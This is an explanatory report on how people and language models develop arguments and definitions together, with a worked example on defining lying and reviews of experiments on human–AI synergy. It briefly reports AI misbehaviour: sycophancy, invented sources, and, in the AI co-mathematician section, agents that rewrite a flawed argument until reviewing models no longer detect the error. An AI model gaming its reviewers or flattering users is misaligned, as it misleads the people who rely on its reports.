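# Reasoning with Language Models: Methods of Joint Conceptual Work and How to Judge the Results

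## What joint conceptual work is and why it is hard to check

In joint conceptual work, a person and a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) develop arguments, definitions and theories together. A philosopher might ask a model for objections to a draft, an economist might use one to try out definitions of a fair division, and a researcher might ask for ten possible explanations, keep two and rewrite one of those. The results are hard to check because much of this work concerns questions that no experiment or proof can settle. An error in a published argument about justice can go unnoticed for decades, whereas an error in computer code usually makes a test fail eventually.

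The idea of thinking with a computer is much older than language models. In *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, Licklider (1960) complained that computers could solve only problems that someone had already formulated. He wanted them to help with the formulating too, by turning up flaws in the user's reasoning as it went along. People would set the goals, propose the hypotheses, choose the criteria and do the evaluating, and the machine would do the routine work in between. When Licklider tracked his own working hours in 1957, he found that about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time went into getting ready to think, mostly by searching, calculating and plotting. In *Augmenting Human Intellect*, Engelbart (1962) proposed to improve the whole system of a trained person with their tools, language and methods. He expected gains for anyone who thinks in symbols, including English prose, and titled one part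 of the work "Structuring an Argument". Licklider left the hypotheses to people, but a language model can write a hypothesis, an objection to it and a reply to the objection within a minute.

### Why fluent text is weak evidence

A language model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function whose numerical settings a computer adjusts, step by step, until the output fits the training examples. It operates on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a text, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next; the software picks a likely one, adds it to the text and repeats the computation until the answer is complete. As Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, explain, the settings come from two rounds of training. In pretraining the network learns to predict the next token across what may be trillions of words from websites,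 books and articles. In posttraining developers train it further on sample conversations and on people's rankings of its answers, so that it follows instructions and replies in ways that people prefer. (Such training can also encourage sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter its user at the expense of accuracy.)

The fact that a model was trained to predict words does not show that it can do nothing else. Millière and Buckner call that inference the redescription fallacy, because it mistakes the objective that shaped a system for a full description of what the system does. But where nobody can check the answer, training can reward only text that resembles a good answer, so a reader can infer little about the reasoning from the resemblance. Reading the "reasoning trace" that many recent models write before they answer does not help much either. Models that write traces do better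 on reasoning tasks, but Millière and Buckner point to evidence that a trace's logical validity can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is correct.

Mathematics illustrates the problem well because a reader can inspect every step. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) describes proofs by leading models, including GPT-5.2, that failed on trivial logical errors. The researchers took proofs with such errors from each of nine top models, extracted one bad step from each proof, and asked the model that wrote it whether the step's conclusion followed from its premises. According to the paper, the models answer such questions correctly when the step stands alone, and even rate them as trivial, so they made errors in full proofs that they could recognize in isolation. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level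 Mathematics* (2026) calls proofs of this sort "fluently wrong" because the errors lie in a few unjustified claims on which the rest of the proof depends. In its audit of eight proofs from a Flash model, the error in each was a premise introduced without justification. Eight proofs is a small sample, but the pattern matters for conceptual work, where such a premise is harder to spot because few arguments list their premises.

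Readers of scientific papers have long treated polished, complex prose as a rough sign of careful work. Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models*, tested that habit on preprints, which are papers posted before peer review. Among preprints from 2023 to mid-2024 with no sign of model assistance, more complex writing was associated with a higher chance of publication in a peer-reviewed venue. Among those whose abstracts showed signs of assistance, it was associated with a lower chance. The method for detecting assistance is imperfect, the study does not establish a cause, and its data end before reasoning models were available. The study also does not determine whether the papers or the people judging them had changed.

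Zheng (2026), in *Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?*, examined that last point using 124,615 human reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, between 2018 and 2025. At the start of the period, abstracts that were one standard deviation above the year's average in elaborate general vocabulary received review scores about 0.14 standard deviations higher, other features of the text being equal. By the end, the advantage had disappeared (−0.015). Zheng attributes the change to reviewers no longer rewarding a feature that now took almost no effort to produce.

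A reviewer who distrusts the prose of a scientific paper can check its data and methods, but people now ask language models many questions whose answers can't be checked this way.

### Conceptual questions

Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*, a collection of arguments with expert ratings, define a conceptual question roughly by two properties:

1. Nobody has a realistically accessible ground truth for it, and there is no widely accepted method for resolving it.
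2. People can still make progress on it by considering and debating arguments.

A question can be unanswered without being conceptual. Nobody yet knows whether the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, is true, but mathematicians agree that a proof or a counterexample would settle it. Finding out whether a certain chemical causes cancer may take years of animal studies and records of exposed workers, and toxicologists may disagree about any one of those studies, but they share methods for resolving the disagreement.

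Utilitarianism is the theory that the best act is the one that produces the most well-being overall. There is no agreed method for settling whether it is right. Someone can show that the theory requires a repugnant act in a certain case, but its supporters and critics then disagree about whether this counts against the theory or against our feeling of repugnance.

Such a dispute can still make progress. Cooper and colleagues imagine that Alice proposes utilitarianism and Bob has two replies. He may point to cases like the trolley problem, in which our judgment of an act seems to depend on more than its consequences, or he may object that the theory fails when the amounts of well-being are infinite. A reader with no view on utilitarianism can assess both replies. Bob can make the objection from infinity very hard to fault, but it is nearly irrelevant if Alice has limited her claim to a finite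 world. The trolley objection challenges a more central part of the theory, but it always relies on intuition.

From examples like this, Cooper and colleagues conclude that people can evaluate arguments more easily than final answers, especially when they see an argument next to the others in its debate. They admit that they have little theory to support this, but point out that although few of the large philosophical debates have ever ended, both sides often agree on which arguments are important, and textbooks teach those arguments. This is decent evidence that people can agree about arguments, but weaker evidence that they are right when they agree, since philosophers on both sides learned from much the same textbooks.

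Many real questions combine a conceptual part with a part that is easier to check. For example, choosing a voting rule for a town is partly a mathematical problem. Suppose three voters rank three candidates in these orders: A, B, C; B, C, A; and C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Whoever wins, a majority would rather have had somebody else. So no rule can always name a winner and also never name one whom a majority ranks below another candidate. This is easy to verify. Which of the two requirements the town should give up is a conceptual question, and so is whether "a majority would rather have had somebody else" captures what people mean by an unfair result. A model's answer may move from the proof to a recommendation without marking the change, and checking the proof does not tell the reader whether the recommendation is sound.

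### Products, partners and the record of who did what

Conceptual products are the results of conceptual work. The debate over approval voting, in which people may vote for every candidate they approve of, can illustrate the main kinds. An *argument* for approval voting is that voters don't have to vote tactically. An *objection* is that a voter who likes A and B almost equally, and fears that B may beat A, still has to decide tactically whether to vote for B. People debating this may then need a *definition* of an honest vote, or a *distinction* between a dishonest vote and one that is honest but tactical. More ambitious products would include a *theory* of what makes any voting rule fair and a *research proposal* for finding out how voters behave under approval voting.

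Joint work means that a person and a language model both contribute to the content of such a product. A scholar who has a model fix the grammar of a finished essay is not doing joint work. The distinction is not always clear, because a correction can change a claim. Zheng cites research in which models altered the meaning of texts when asked only to correct the grammar.

At the opposite end, the model does the research by itself. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) rates autonomy from 0 to 5. At level 0, the program performs only the calculations, searches and transformations that someone explicitly requests. At level 2, it may propose hypotheses, but people do much of the selecting and approving. A level 4 system poses its own subsidiary questions and runs experiments within a broad domain that people have set. A level 5 system finds the important problems and produces knowledge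 with no human intervention in the discovery. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a guide for mathematicians and machine-learning researchers, has a similar five-level scale and notes that one project can use different levels for different tasks.

Joint work falls in the middle of these scales, but their levels do not define it, because they measure how much people intervene rather than what they contribute. Someone who rejects eight of a model's ten hypotheses and repairs a ninth has shaped the content, while someone who names a topic and publishes whatever the model returns has not. *Puzzles to Paradigms* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of collaboration between people and AI agents in science, uses a broader definition. It includes any system in which agents contribute to the scientific work and human decisions remain relevant to the final output, which could cover a system where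 a person only approves the output.

Placing an essay or theory on this map requires knowing its provenance, the record of which person or model contributed what to it, and how. The finished text rarely shows this. Licklider expected that the contributions of people and machines would often be too blended to separate neatly. His example was a decision for which the person and the computer had both recalled relevant precedents, and the computer then suggested the course that the person's intuition already favoured. Much joint work with a language model has this form. A user hints at a view, the model states it well, and a week later the user may sincerely remember having thought of it. Liang and colleagues want evaluations to cover provenance because a system can deliver a seemingly correct output after losing the evidence, the disagreements and the human accountability behind it.

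### What the evidence has to answer

Three questions matter to anyone who does this work or reads its results: whether the collaboration improves the product, who is responsible for the product, and how anyone can tell that it is good. The answer to the first depends on the answer to the last, since a study that reports better essays has relied on a person or a machine to judge them.

Researchers increasingly use a model judge, a language model that scores or ranks texts or ideas. In the collection by Cooper and colleagues, an expert took about 5 to 15 minutes to rate one objection to a short text, whereas a model can rate thousands overnight. But a model judge can differ from human reviewers in ways that overall agreement doesn't reveal. Zheng's study compared human reviews of ICLR submissions with 81,850 machine reviews of submissions from the same years, all generated by one model family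 with one prompt in early 2025. The weight that the machine reviews gave to elaborate vocabulary hardly changed, from 0.080 for the oldest submissions to 0.082 for the newest. The model judge kept rewarding a feature that human reviewers had stopped rewarding, yet its agreement with them on total scores looked ordinary throughout, so a researcher who checked only that agreement would have missed the difference. The exact figures deserve some caution because Zheng measured vocabulary only in the abstracts, while the machine had read the whole papers.

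Each kind of study helps answer a different part of these questions. Controlled experiments randomly assign people to work with or without a model, so they can show that access to the model caused a difference. They show this only for the outcomes the researchers measured and the models they used, which are often a year or more behind those on sale. When a theory implies a prediction, researchers can compare it with later data, which can count for or against the theory however well it reads. This doesn't work for the parts of a question on which no data bear, such as which demand on a voting rule to give up. Experts can still rate the arguments on those parts, and their ratings can show how far qualified readers agree and whether a model judge agrees with them, but the standard is still the readers' own judgment.

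Interviews and case reports document the work as it happens and can show who suggested what, who checked it and who put their name to it. They cannot show what the same person would have produced alone. They bear more directly on responsibility, because assigning credit or blame depends on the facts they supply. Whether a person should answer for an argument that a model wrote is a further, largely conceptual question.

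## How people and models reason together

A person's contribution to joint work depends largely on how the person and the model divide it. The five methods below differ in who writes the first version, who decides what to keep, and what record remains. Many projects combine several of them.

| Method | The person supplies | The model returns | Who selects | What remains as a record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
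| Drafting and objecting | A draft claim or argument | Objections and counterexamples | The person | Drafts and objections |
| Branching | An opening text | Many continuations of it | The person | A tree of continuations |
| Developing and checking | A question and goals | An argument and another model's review of it | Reviewing models, then the person | Reviews and failed attempts |
| Mapping or formalizing | An informal argument | Numbered claims, a diagram or a proof | The person, sometimes with proof-checking software | Every premise and step |
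| Shared discussion | A question or a comment | Replies that the whole group can see | The group | The discussion and any votes |

A constructed example accompanies the methods. A person wants to define lying and begins with this:

*Definition 1. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false, with the intent to deceive.*

The example, including the model's replies, is invented, but its cases come from a real debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008, revised 2015), the traditional definition of lying also requires that the speaker make a statement they believe to be false and intend the hearer to believe it.

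### The person drafts and the model objects

In the simplest method, a person drafts a claim and the reasons for it, asks the model for objections, discards the bad ones and revises the draft to answer the rest. This helps counter confirmation bias, the tendency to look for support for what one already believes.

Proleptic reasoning means anticipating an objection, stating it charitably and answering it in advance. In *The use of large language models as scaffolds for proleptic reasoning*, Kudina, Ballsun-Stanton and Alfano (2025) argue that even an unreliable model can help students practise this, because students learn by working out whether an objection is any good. Ballsun-Stanton compares ChatGPT to a drunk tutor who always sounds certain and is usually right.

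The argument works better for students than for researchers, because refuting a confused objection gives a student practice but wastes a researcher's time. Kudina and colleagues expect models to be most valuable to learners who already have a lot of background knowledge, and they report that students who used a model to produce better work spent more time on it.

In the example, the person asks for counterexamples to Definition 1, and the model returns three:

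- A prisoner wants to mislead his guards, so he says that his comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He believes this is false, but by chance the comrade really is there.
- Mary saw her ex-boyfriend last night. When her current boyfriend asks whether she has seen him this week, she replies, truthfully, that he has been ill for a fortnight.
- A student who cheated in an exam tells the dean that he didn't. He thinks the dean knows he is guilty and doesn't expect to be believed, but the dean punishes only students who confess.

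The person decides that the prisoner and Mary leave the definition standing. It counts the prisoner as a liar, which seems right although his statement was true, and it counts Mary as misleading but not lying, which also seems right. The student is a real problem. He seems to be lying, yet he isn't trying to deceive anyone. Philosophers call this a bald-faced lie. The person therefore drops the condition about intent:

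*Definition 2. To lie is to assert something one believes to be false.*

None of this is new. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses all three cases and credits the student case to the philosopher Thomas Carson, who published it in 2006. Roy Sorensen wrote about bald-faced lies in 2007 and defined lying as "just asserting what one does not believe", which is almost Definition 2. The objection's age doesn't weaken it, but someone who first encounters it in a chat with a model could easily mistake it for a discovery.

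Counterexamples are useful to ask for because the person can test them against the definition. Requests for general criticism have worked less well. *Philosophical Cyborg (Part 1)* (ukc10014, Leventov and NicholasKees, 2023), a post on the internet forum LessWrong, describes an attempt to use GPT-4 to help write a reply to a philosophical essay on whether an AI that did not share human goals could still be a worthy successor to humanity. Giving the model the whole draft and hoping for something interesting tended to fail. Picking one section, choosing a relevant article and asking for comments on that section alone worked better. The model readily supported whatever a leading question suggested and was hard to prompt into useful criticism.

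### The model proposes and the person selects

A person can ask a model for many continuations of the same text, keep the promising ones and continue from them. This is meant to get past the most obvious answer, which matters because posttraining can make a model's replies to the same prompt resemble one another. *The Compleat Cybornaut* (2023), a practical guide, calls this problem mode collapse.

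In 2023 a group of AI safety researchers built a practice on this method and called it cyborgism. In *Cyborgism*, Kees and Janus (2023) wanted to speed up research on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, without building AI agents that pursue goals by themselves. They planned for a person to set the goals and direction while the model generated text. They preferred base models, which have been pretrained but not yet trained to act as assistants. A base model continues documents rather than following instructions, so it may respond to a short question by repeating it or changing the subject. But it can imitate a very wide range of writers and lines of thought, and Kees and Janus believed that posttraining destroyed much of that range.

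Their main tool was Loom, a program that displays the continuations as a branching tree. *The Compleat Cybornaut* describes the procedure roughly as follows:

1. The person writes an opening text that demonstrates the kind of writing they want, often as a dialogue.
2. The model generates five to ten continuations.
3. The person reads them, prunes the bad branches and has the model continue the good ones. A few levels down, one or two continuations per step are usually enough.
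4. If a promising branch turns dull, the person asks for more continuations or raises the temperature, a setting that makes the software choose unlikely tokens more often.
5. The person exports the tree and may develop the best branches with a posttrained model, which is better at logic and facts.

When a person prunes the tree, every branch they keep becomes part of the input for what follows. Someone who writes only the opening can therefore still steer the text a long way by choosing among branches, but only in directions that the model's continuations happen to take.

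Kees and Janus argue that erratic output is an advantage when only the best results matter. For example, if the quality of a model's ideas follows a bell curve, the best of ten ideas will be, on average, about 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. A steady model with a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1 then produces a best idea worth 2.54, while an erratic model with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2 produces a better one, worth 3.08.

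This assumes that the person always recognizes the best idea. If the person's judgment correlates with true quality only to a degree *r*, and both follow bell curves, the idea they pick has an expected quality of

mean + 1.54 × *r* × standard deviation.

When *r* is 0.5, the steady model yields 1.77 and the erratic one 1.54. The erratic model is better in this example only when *r* exceeds about 0.65. Nobody can measure *r* directly on a conceptual question, because the true quality of the ideas is unknown.

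ukc10014 and colleagues tried this with code-davinci-002, a base model, to find questions and lines of research for their essay, and once had it simulate a panel of philosophers and other writers. They kept the tree wide and shallow because, on long branches, the original task dropped out of the model's context window and the output became repetitive or went off track. The model also invented sources, including an author called "Genersurzenko, V.", although the ideas it attributed to them seemed reasonable. It was useful for surveying unfamiliar topics, but the person did most of the planning and reasoning and had to read all the output. They call the investigation informal, and I know of no reason to give it more weight than one careful user's experience.

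Newer systems seek variety among posttrained models instead. *AgentPanel* (Cui, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a public internet forum where 467 agents discuss scientific questions. Each agent is a language model with its own instructions about what to take part in and how to write, and together the agents use more than 20 models. Some agents see little beyond the original question, some see a few earlier answers, and others see much of the discussion. Limiting what agents see reduces computing costs and should also keep them from all following the first answer.

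On 100 topics from a test of scientific idea generation, AgentPanel's agents that used the model GLM-5 scored higher on feasibility than a system in which copies of the same model debated in fixed rounds (6.00 against 4.08). They scored slightly lower on originality (6.40 against 6.77). The gain in feasibility is useful, but it doesn't show that the forum helps produce less obvious ideas. In a separate study with 20 participants, 65 per cent preferred AgentPanel to their usual language-model tools for the breadth of research directions it offered.

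In the constructed example, the person now writes "People can also knowingly say false things without lying, for instance when" and asks for eight continuations. Three concern jokes or irony, two concern novels, one concerns a servant who politely says that "Madam is not at home", and one makes no sense. The person keeps the eighth, in which an actor playing a murderer says on stage, "I killed the king." The actor believes that this is false, and nobody would call him a liar, but he may count as one under Definition 2. Definition 1 excluded him because it required an intent to deceive, a condition the person removed so that bald-faced lies would count as lies.

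### One model develops and another checks

A person who works with one model has to find its mistakes alone. Some systems therefore have a second model, or another copy of the first, check the work, while the person directs it and settles disputes. This may help, because in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs*, models that made errors when writing longer proofs recognized those errors when shown the steps in isolation.

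The most developed system of this kind works on mathematics. Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues (2026), in *AI co-mathematician*, describe a workspace that Google DeepMind built on its Gemini models and opened to a small number of mathematicians. They designed it to stop agents from taking invalid shortcuts, inventing lemmas and claiming success too early. A project runs like this:

1. The user describes a problem. A coordinating agent asks what exactly the user wants to find out and writes a list of goals, which the user edits and approves before any research begins.
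2. The coordinator starts several parallel workstreams. One might search the literature while another writes code, or one might try to prove a claim while another tries to disprove it.
3. Each workstream writes a report, and several reviewing agents check its logic, references and code. The workstream can finish only when all of them approve.
4. If a report cannot pass, the system marks it as unfinished and warns the user. It also keeps the failed attempt on file.
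5. The user can read any report, suggest a different approach or start another workstream while the agents are still working.

The mathematician Marc Lackenby used the system on an open problem from the Kourovka Notebook, a collection of problems in group theory. One can describe a finite group by a list of generators and a list of equations, called relations, that they satisfy. The problem asks whether every finite group has such a description from which no relation can be removed without making the group infinite. One workstream first searched for descriptions without this property. It found some, but they did not settle the question, since the same groups might have other descriptions that had it. Then a reviewing agent noticed a method that might prove the answer was yes, and the workstream switched to writing up the proof. A reviewer found a gap in the proof, so the system labelled it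 incorrect.

Lackenby read the rejected proof anyway. He thought its strategy was very clever and saw how to fill the gap. The system wrote out the corrected proof, and Lackenby generalized the result and added examples. A final machine review found two minor errors, which he fixed. He saw the proof only because the system had kept its failed attempts, and repairing it required knowledge of the field. He told the developers that the system works best when the user is familiar with the area.

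This is one of the successes that Zheng and colleagues chose to present, and they say that other users found the system less effective. Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the system without a user's guidance on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems whose answers a program can check. Epoch AI ran the test itself, and the developers did not see the problems. The system solved 23 of 48 (48 per cent), while Gemini 3.1 Pro, the model it builds on, had solved 19 per cent. Newer models have since scored much higher. The difference suggests that the system as a whole helped, but it also used more computation than the model alone, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the reviews.

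Review by models has drawbacks. An agent that can't fix an error in an argument sometimes rewrites the argument until the reviewers no longer detect the error. In other cases the reviewers never agree, and the revisions get worse with every round. Even when a run succeeds, an expert can need days to check a 20-page proof attempt that the system produced in minutes. When two models approve a definition of lying, their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be for a proof, because mathematicians agree on what a gap in a proof is and no such shared standard exists for definitions of lying.

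For questions like that, the person may need to moderate more actively. *Towards AI as Colleagues* (Quan, Albassam et al., 2026) introduces MultiColleagues, a system in which the user selects several "colleagues" with different professional backgrounds, all run by OpenAI's GPT-4o. The conversation stops after every reply, which keeps the agents from overwhelming the user with text. The user can then type a response, let the colleagues continue, or call a facilitator, another agent that summarizes the discussion and asks whether to explore further or narrow it down. Twenty participants tried both this system and a single agent. They rated their results with MultiColleagues higher in quality and novelty, but they were judging their own work. The colleagues are also less independent than their different professions suggest, because they all run on GPT-4o and can share its mistakes.

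In the lying example, the person asks a second model to check Definition 2 against the student and the actor. It reports that the verdict depends on what "assert" means:

- If asserting means uttering a declarative sentence, the actor is lying.
- If asserting means trying to make somebody believe the sentence, the actor is not lying, but neither is the student, so the bald-faced lie escapes again.

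The first model suggests a repair, which is to treat asserting something as guaranteeing that it is true. On this view, the student guarantees the truth of what he says because he is answering an official question, while the actor guarantees nothing. Carson defended a similar definition, in which a liar "warrants the truth" of a statement. But the second model finds an objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Carson also wrote that a person guarantees something only if they invite or influence others to believe it, and the student doesn't invite the dean to believe anything, because the dean already knows the truth.

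Sorensen proposes instead that a lie must be believable to someone whose only evidence is the assertion. This allows the student's statement to count as a lie, but also the actor's, because someone who heard only his words and didn't know he was acting might believe them. The person decides to keep Definition 2 for now and to mark "assert" as undefined.

### Turning an argument into a map or a proof

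Many arguments fail at a premise that nobody wrote down. To expose it, the person can have a model break the text into numbered claims, supply the missing premises and show which claims support or oppose which. A diagram of these relations is an argument map. The person then has to check that the numbered version still makes the argument they meant. The dispute about the student comes down to three claims:

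1. Everyone who lies intends to deceive.
2. The student lies.
3. The student does not intend to deceive.

Claims 1 and 2 imply that the student intends to deceive, which contradicts claim 3, so at least one of the three is false. Verifying this takes one line, but it doesn't show which claim to give up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that philosophers disagree about which one to reject. Carson and Sorensen reject claim 1. Defenders of the traditional definition can reject claim 2, because a denial made without intent to deceive is not a lie by their definition. Others reject claim 3 and argue that the student does intend to deceive. The person in the example had given up claim 1 without noticing that they could reject claim 2 or claim 3 instead.

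A formal proof goes further than a map because a program called a proof assistant checks each step. The person or the model first translates every claim into a logical language. Nobody then has to trust the model's reasoning from premises to conclusion. The AI co-mathematician does not do this yet. Zheng and colleagues say that a formal prover such as DeepMind's AlphaProof would raise confidence in its results, but only where existing libraries of formal mathematics can express them. Formal proof is harder to apply to lying, because a proof assistant would accept the derivation above even if "lies" meant "sings". A person must judge whether the translation captures what lying is.

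Some of the best-known results in moral philosophy and social choice theory are proofs that several attractive principles cannot all be true. The economist Amartya Sen published one in 1970. Suppose Ann and Ben have one copy of a scandalous book. Either Ann reads it, Ben reads it, or nobody does.

- Ann would like nobody to read it. Failing that, she would rather read it herself than let Ben enjoy it.
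- Ben would most like Ann to read it, because he thinks it would do her good. Failing that, he would rather read it himself than see it go unread.

Two principles determine which outcomes are better. The first is that one outcome is better than another if everyone prefers it. The second is that when the choice is between one person reading the book and nobody reading it, that person's preference determines which is better. Nobody reading is better than Ann reading, because Ann prefers it and the choice is hers. Ann reading is better than Ben reading, because both of them prefer it. Ben reading is better than nobody reading, because Ben prefers it and the choice is his. The ranking is therefore circular, and no outcome is best.

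One proposal is to have models search for more results like this. A model would combine plausible principles and try to derive contradictions, perhaps dozens at a time, another model would discard those that merely restate known theorems, and a person would judge the rest. This is appealing because moral philosophy produces little else whose correctness anyone can check so easily. But a correct proof can still be worthless, because it may be a special case of Sen's theorem under new names, a definition may already contain the conclusion, or nobody may hold the principles it refutes. Recognizing which results matter still requires the kind of judgment that the method was supposed to spare people.

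### Several people share the model's context

When colleagues consult a model separately, each gets replies shaped by a conversation the others have not seen. One may have told the model to assume that bald-faced lies are lies, and another may have told it the opposite. If they share one conversation, everyone can see which assumptions the model received and who introduced them. Liang and colleagues say such a group needs common ground (a shared understanding of the goals, assumptions and evidence) and awareness (the ability to see what others have done and what has changed). Both terms come from research on cooperative work.

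AgentPanel is a forum where people and agents share permanent discussion threads. Users can post questions, reply to agents, vote answers up or down, star them and request a summary report. Between March and July 2026, the forum had 284 human users and 1,508 question threads. Agents wrote most of the content, including more than 166,000 comments on answers or other comments. To limit costs, Cui and colleagues set daily interaction limits for agents and let them stay out of a discussion when they had nothing useful to add.

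Votes help users find good answers. Answers with a combined total of at least three upvotes and stars tended to score higher in the researchers' quality ratings. But agents can vote too, so a popular answer is not necessarily one that people chose. Votes also don't commit a thread's users to a conclusion. A group that wants to decide together still has to set its own rules, such as who has a say, whether people state their views before they read the model's, and what happens when they disagree.

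Liang and colleagues warn that agents that help judge contested work can favour the majority opinion and obscure real differences, and they want evaluations to test whether disagreement is preserved. In the lying example, two colleagues join the conversation. One accepts Definition 2. The other thinks the student's denial is not a lie because both sides understand it as a formality, like the servant's "Madam is not at home". The model writes in its summary that the group has agreed to drop the intent condition. The second colleague corrects the summary, and the group records that one of its three members rejects claim 2.

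### What the log looks like

A log for the constructed example could look like this:

| Step | Contributor | Contribution | Earlier source | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Person | Definition 1 | Traditional definition | Revised at step 3 |
| 2 | First model | Prisoner, Mary and student cases | All three in the literature; the student is Carson's | Person keeps the student |
| 3 | Person | Drops the intent condition (Definition 2) | Sorensen, almost word for word | Kept provisionally |
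| 4 | First model | Eight continuations | Acting, irony and fiction are standard cases | Person keeps the actor |
| 5 | Second model | Shows that "assert" is ambiguous | Known dispute about assertion | Person marks the term as undefined |
| 6 | First model | Asserting as guaranteeing the truth | Carson | Second model objects; left open |
| 7 | First model | The three conflicting claims | Positions in the literature | Person checks them and still rejects claim 1 |
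| 8 | Second colleague | Rejects claim 2 | Defenders of the traditional definition | Group records the disagreement |

The column for earlier sources considerably changes who gets credit for the ideas. Without it, the student and the dean seem to be the model's idea, and Definition 2 seems to be the person's. Filling it in requires a literature search, and because models invent sources, someone has to open each one to check that it exists.

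Existing tools keep parts of such a log automatically. Loom can export its tree, and MultiColleagues stores its conversations. The AI co-mathematician comes closest to recording origins, because margin notes in its reports link claims to their sources. A sample note credits a shortcut in a search to the user's suggestion and a numerical bound to a published paper. But a log contains only what somebody typed. If the person had been thinking about bald-faced lies for a week before the model mentioned the student, the entry at step 2 would still credit the model.

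## Experiments that compare work with and without a model

Even a complete log can't show whether the person in the lying example would have found a better definition alone. Controlled experiments can address that question, but the conclusions they support depend on exactly which conditions they compare.

### Augmentation and synergy

Suppose graders score the same task done in three ways. Let *P* be the average score of people working alone, *M* the average for the model working alone, and *T* the average for people and the model working together.

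- There is *augmentation* when *T* > *P*.
- There is *synergy* when *T* > *P* and *T* > *M*, so that the two together beat the better of the two alone.

In an invented example, people alone average 60 out of 100 on an essay, the model alone averages 75, and people with the model average 70. This is augmentation, because people scored higher with the model than without it, but it isn't synergy, because the model scored higher alone. A study that never had the model write alone would show only the ten-point gain.

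Researchers divide each difference by the standard deviation of the scores so that they can combine studies that use different scales. Hedges' *g* is this ratio with a correction for small samples. If the essay scores have a standard deviation of 20, *g* is about 0.5 for augmentation and about −0.25 for synergy.

### Pooled results from hundreds of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is a meta-analysis of 370 such differences from 106 experiments, each of which measured people alone, an AI system alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than the people alone, which is augmentation (*g* = 0.64, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.53 to 0.74). It did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, so there was no synergy (*g* = −0.23, from −0.39 to −0.07). The invented essays show the same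 pattern.

Two tasks from one of the experiments they discuss show how much the result can vary even when the interface, participant pool and AI accuracy are the same.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together | Synergy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% | No |
| Classifying pictures of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% | Yes |

The pattern held across the whole collection. People and AI together did better than either alone when people had outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI had outperformed people (*g* = −0.54). In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are better than the AI at a task are also better at telling when to overrule it. If they are right, someone who judges arguments better than a model does should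 gain from working with one. On conceptual questions, though, people can't easily find out whether their judgement is better than the model's.

The results also depended on the kind of task. On decision tasks, where people chose among fixed options, the combination did worse than the better partner (*g* = −0.27). On creation tasks, where they produced open-ended content, it did slightly better (*g* = 0.19). Writing an argument is a creation task, but the estimate for these tasks rests on only 34 of the 370 differences, and its confidence interval runs from −0.09 to 0.48. The data support the claim that combinations do better on creation tasks than on decision tasks, but they don't establish synergy on creation tasks.

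These experiments appeared between January 2020 and June 2023, and most of them used older kinds of AI that don't generate text. In *AutoAnalysis*, the same three researchers (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) describe a system in which AI agents search for new experiments on generative AI, extract the numbers and update the averages. A run from October 2026 covered 1,955 differences from 420 papers, almost none of which had been in the earlier collection. The averages were much the same, at *g* = 0.53 for augmentation and *g* = −0.35 for synergy.

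The second figure is less certain than the first. About 450 experiments contributed to the estimate of augmentation, but only 54 of them also tested the AI alone. Without the eight most unusual of these 54, the second figure shrinks to −0.20. The agents may also have made mistakes. The researchers checked only 30 papers at each of three stages, which they call a sanity check. An agent built on another company's model checked samples of the same size and disagreed with 10 per cent of the decisions on abstracts and 17 per cent of those on full papers, but found no wrong means, standard deviations or sample sizes. The system accepts only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so many of the models studied are probably well behind those now on sale.

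In the newer collection, combinations of a person and an AI did better when each handled different parts of the task. This suggests that having a person write a draft and a model generate objections may work better than having both do the same job. But the experiments differed in many other ways, so the division of labour may not be the cause.

*Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analyses the 2024 data and recommends giving people explanations from the AI along with outcome feedback, which tells them whether each answer was right. Nobody can give that feedback on a conceptual question, so someone could discuss the definition of lying with a model for years without learning which of the model's objections to distrust.

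### Research proposals with and without AI

These averages cover many kinds of tasks. *Beyond Better Ideas* (Chen, Pradhan and colleagues, 2026) studied something closer to conceptual work. In the study, 35 student teams wrote one-page research proposals, 18 with AI and 17 without. Each team revised its proposal a week later, for a total of 70 proposals. The teams worked on 20 questions about machine learning and language processing. Some were practical, such as how to predict house prices, and others were nearly conceptual, such as how to assess the novelty of a new paper.

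Human reviewers scored every proposal from 1 to 5 on novelty, feasibility, detail and clarity, broad applicability, and soundness, and gave it an overall score. They also ranked the proposals that addressed the same question. The proposals written with AI scored 0.04 points higher overall, with a confidence interval from −0.31 to 0.40. They scored higher on soundness (+0.25) and novelty (+0.19) and lower on feasibility (−0.22), but chance could explain each of these differences.

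This comparison measures neither augmentation nor synergy, because nobody scored the AI's own proposals and the teams without AI consisted of people working together. The surveys identify 19 people in the 18 teams with AI and 31 in the 17 teams without, so the AI probably took the place of a second student. An equal score would then mean the AI was about as useful as a classmate, which is a better result for the AI than "no advantage" suggests. *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (Sankaran and Banerjee, 2026) cites a similar finding from a field experiment at Procter & Gamble, where individuals with AI matched teams without it on innovation tasks.

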